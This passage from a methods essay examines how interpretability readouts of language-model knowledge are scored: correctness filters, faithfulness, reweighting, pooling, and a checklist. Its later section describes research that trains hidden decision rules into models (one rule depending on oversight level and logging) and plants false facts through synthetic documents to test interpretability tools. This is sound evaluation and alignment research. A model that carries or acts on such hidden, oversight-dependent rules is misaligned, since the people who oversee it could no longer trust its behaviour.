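This range comes from not knowing which of the failed facts the model encodes. Estimating the share it encodes would narrow the range, but testing more facts of the same kind would not.

The right estimate depends heavily on the model. The encoding and recall rates that Calderon and colleagues measured imply that the smallest Gemma 3 model had encoded at most 15% of the facts it failed to state. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without thinking, they imply 83% to 94%. (Their test for recall was strict, so these shares would differ for a more lenient filter.)

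| Assumption | Lowest $P(R \mid E)$ | Highest $P(R \mid E)$ |
|---|---|---|
| All passed facts encoded, failed facts unknown | 40% | 79% |
| All passed facts encoded, 15% of failed facts encoded | 65% | 78% |
| All passed facts encoded, 85% of failed facts encoded | 42% | 50% |
| 90% of passed facts encoded, failed facts unknown | 37% | 87% |
| 90% of passed facts encoded, 15% of failed facts encoded | 61% | 86% |

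The filtered accuracy of 75% could be close to the true accuracy for a model like the small Gemma, but it would be at least 25 points too high for a frontier model.

Some studies give only a minimum for the share of failed facts that are encoded. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the probe picked out the true answer for at least 14% of the questions where the models' most likely answer was wrong. If those successes reflect knowledge, at least 14% of the failed questions concerned encoded facts. This minimum changes neither bound in the worked example. Accuracy is highest when exactly 104 of the 520 failed facts (20%) are encoded, so only a minimum above 20% would lower the upper bound.

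The range widens if the model passed some facts by guessing. If 48 of the 480 passed facts were not encoded, the readout may have been right or wrong on all of them. Removing 48 successes lowers the minimum to $312/848$, and removing 48 failures raises the maximum to $464/536$.

The range depends on the share of facts that pass the filter even though the model has not stored them. The 42% of CounterFact answers that may rest on heuristics does not measure this share, because a model can follow a cue and still have the fact stored. With a filter as strict as the four-question test, fewer than 5 of the 1,000 facts would pass without being stored, and the range would be 40% to 80%.

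### Scoring against the model's own answer

An evaluator can avoid the correctness filter altogether by comparing the readout with what the model says. Hernandez and colleagues call this faithfulness. Let $F(\mathbf{s}, c)$ be the final activation that the model computes from a subject's activation $\mathbf{s}$ in a prompt $c$, and let $D$ be the step that turns a final activation into token scores. The linear readout is faithful for that subject if both routes lead to the same top token:

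$$\arg\max_t D(F(\mathbf{s}, c))_t = \arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(\mathbf{s}))_t.$$

The faithfulness score is the share of subjects for which this holds. The model produces some top token for every subject, so no fact has to be discarded.

Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts the model got right, so their scores cover only its correct answers. Rohweder and colleagues scored every subject, including those the model got wrong. On OLMo-3-7B, their linear readout matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of fathers.

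The figure for capitals is probably too high as an estimate for new countries. For each relation, the researchers tried 36 combinations of layer and scaling constant and kept the one that did best on the subjects they scored. Of the 24 countries they scored, eight also appeared as solved examples in the prompt and eight more were used to fit the readout. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error for 24 countries is 9 points, so the best of 36 settings can score well above its true accuracy. The fathers relation has more than 900 people and a standard error below 1 point, so choosing the best setting can hardly have affected its accuracy of 7.5%.

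The 31-country test gives a rough idea of how well the capitals readout generalizes. With the same settings for every country, it named the capital of 12 of the 22 countries that passed the filter, or 55%. It was right on 7 of the 9 from the original dataset and 5 of the 13 the researchers added. Its errors included Paris for Ivory Coast and Geneva for Switzerland. The added countries appear less often in text and are probably harder, so the drop from 87.5% isn't due to the choice of settings alone.

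A faithfulness score can't reveal knowledge that the model fails to state, because a readout that recovers the truth when the model is wrong counts as an error. In the experiment with repeated falsehoods, for example, it would have penalised the attribute lens for nearly all of its correct answers. It also doesn't distinguish recall from guessing, because a readout that reproduces the model's guess counts as a success.

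The two outputs can also match for trivial reasons. Rohweder and colleagues at first found 100% faithfulness for the years in which US presidents were born and elected. OLMo's tokenizer treats the space before a number as a separate token, so the readout and the model were both predicting a space. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

A match also doesn't show that the model uses the information the readout found. Hernandez and colleagues test this separately by running the linear function in reverse. They use the result to change the activation of "Miles Davis" so that the model should name the guitar instead of the trumpet, then check the output. On GPT-J, the readout matched the model for 58% of currencies, but the edits worked 98% of the time. For stars and their constellations, the match rate was 41% and the edits worked 27% of the time.

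Reporting scores against both the truth and the model's own answer gives more information about the failed facts. In the worked example, suppose the readout returned the truth for 104 of them, the model's own wrong answer for 260, and something else for 156. If the model's usual answer was wrong for every failed fact, faithfulness over all 1,000 facts is $(360 + 260)/1{,}000 = 62\%$. Half of the readout's results on the failed facts would then accurately report the model's mistakes, but scoring against the truth counts them as errors.

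### Reweighting to the original mix of facts

Readers often have only the filtered results. If a study reports accuracy and coverage by relation, they can at least undo the change in the mix of relations. Let $N_r$ be the number of facts in relation $r$ before filtering, $N$ the total, and $a_r$ the accuracy on the facts that passed. The reweighted accuracy is

$$\hat{a} = \sum_r \frac{N_r}{N}\, a_r.$$

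In the worked example, this gives $0.3 \times 85\% + 0.3 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 57\% \approx 69\%$, compared with 75% before reweighting.

The same calculation is possible for GPT-J with the faithfulness scores and fact counts that Hernandez and colleagues report for their 26 factual relations. Averaged over the facts that passed the filter, faithfulness is about 45%. If the relations are instead weighted by their fact counts before filtering, it is just under 39%, mainly because the filter had reduced the share of facts about parents' names. If every relation counts equally, it is 48%.

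Treating the reweighted figure as an estimate of $P(R)$ assumes that failed facts are as easy to read out as passed facts in the same relation. This assumption is false in the worked example, where the reweighted figure is 69% but the true accuracy over all facts is 46.4%. Splitting each relation further, for instance by the subject's popularity, makes the assumption more plausible, but a relation or subgroup with no passed facts has no measured accuracy to reweight.

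Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. Each fact about a person's mother that passes the filter stands for more than four original facts, while each one about an athlete's sport stands for 1.25. As a result, the 480 facts provide about as much information as 363 equally weighted ones.

### Partial pooling for small tasks

Evaluators often drop small tasks because their scores are noisy. Partial pooling lets them keep these tasks by moving each score towards the average of all tasks, with the largest adjustments for the smallest tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a suitable model, in which each task's number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution and the tasks' underlying accuracies follow a beta distribution. If that beta distribution has mean $\mu$ and strength $k$, the estimate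 for a task with $y$ correct answers out of $n$ is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{y + k\mu}{n + k}.$$

This is the same as adding $k$ imaginary facts with average accuracy $\mu$. With $\mu = 60\%$ and $k = 20$, a score of 14 out of 15 (93%) becomes $26/35$, or 74%, while 280 out of 300 (also 93%) becomes $292/320$, or 91%. The evaluator estimates $\mu$ and $k$ from all the tasks together. The more the tasks differ in accuracy beyond what chance would produce, the smaller $k$ will be.

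*DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models' performance varies between languages, uses a hierarchical model partly because many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. An ordinary regression with a separate term for each combination would leave those noisy results as they are.

Pooling assumes that, before seeing the scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher score on one task than on another. This assumption is false for probes on relations where every subject has a different answer. A probe can't score above zero on capitals, but after 0 correct answers out of 15, the formula would raise its estimated accuracy to 34%. The evaluator should pool such relations separately or include the number of subjects per answer in the pooling model.

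*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual standard-error intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred examples. It found that resampling the data (the bootstrap) also performs poorly and that Bayesian intervals are much more reliable. None of these methods corrects for the filter, because the estimates still describe only the facts that passed it.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

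The bounds above are wide because nobody knows exactly what a model has stored. Some researchers avoid this problem by training the information into the model themselves. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input has ten named fields, and the rule depends on one to four of them. In one example, it depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk.

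Pando still filters for correctness, but it filters models instead of facts. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time on validation data. Evaluators who do this should report how many models they discarded, for the same reason they should report coverage.

To test an interpretability method, the researchers give a language model ten of the studied model's decisions and the method's output on those ten inputs. The language model infers a rule, and a second language model uses it to predict the studied model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match the studied model's own decisions, so it measures a form of faithfulness. A baseline receives only the ten decisions, so any gain over it must come from the method's output.

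For models not trained to explain their decisions, the baseline scored 75.0%. Relevance patching, which traces how much each field contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.7%. The logit lens (74.6%) and a method based on sparse autoencoders (74.9%) did not improve on the baseline.

Knowing the rule also let Zhong and colleagues investigate why. Which field was being examined accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether that field mattered to the decision accounted for a further 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

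This control makes the models less realistic. The fields have explicit labels, the rules are short, and the models are small. Zhong and colleagues argue that negative results are still informative, because a method that fails in this simple setting is unlikely to work in a harder one.

That argument assumes that planting a rule doesn't make a model harder to read, and there is evidence against this. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 of the Pando models in *How to train your model organism* (2026). The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored only 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge can't tell it from the original model's. Planting the same rules with a different training method improved both scores significantly.

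The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how the logit lens's results changed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens's poor result in Pando may partly reflect damage to the models from training.

Planting can also make a readout's task too easy. In another set of models, Wang and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents left traces of the planted behaviour in the activations even when the models processed unrelated text, and a probe can exploit these traces. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts trained into models, deals with this by planting true facts as well, so a probe that only recognises synthetic training data can't separate the true facts from the false ones.

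Li and colleagues suggest getting known differences more naturally, by using facts that one model could have learned and another could not, because the second model's training data ended earlier. This avoids artificial training, but the evaluator again has to test whether the first model actually learned each fact.

### A checklist for published figures

A reader can use these questions to judge a reported readout accuracy:

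- What share of the original facts does the figure cover, and which step removed the rest? With an accuracy of $a$ on the facts that passed and a coverage of $c$, accuracy on the full list can be anywhere from $ac$ to $ac + 1 - c$.
- Does the study report results on the failed facts? If so, calculate the bounds for encoded facts before accepting a claim about what the model knows.
- Does the filter use the same prompt, token limit or scoring rule as one of the methods under comparison?
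- Could the model have passed the filter by guessing, for example because there are few possible answers?
- Is the target the truth or the model's own answer?
- Does the score depend on a complete answer, the first token, or a string anywhere in the text? Check whether people graded a sample.
- How many attempts did each method have per fact, and did the baseline have as many?
- Did the researchers choose the layer and other settings on the facts they scored?
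- Which tasks are missing, and did the reason for leaving them out depend on the results?
- Does the average weight tasks or facts equally, and does the ranking change under the other weighting?
- How many different subjects are in the test set?
- What would a text-only model score, and what would always giving the most frequent answer score?
- If the researchers planted the facts, does the model still behave normally on other tasks?
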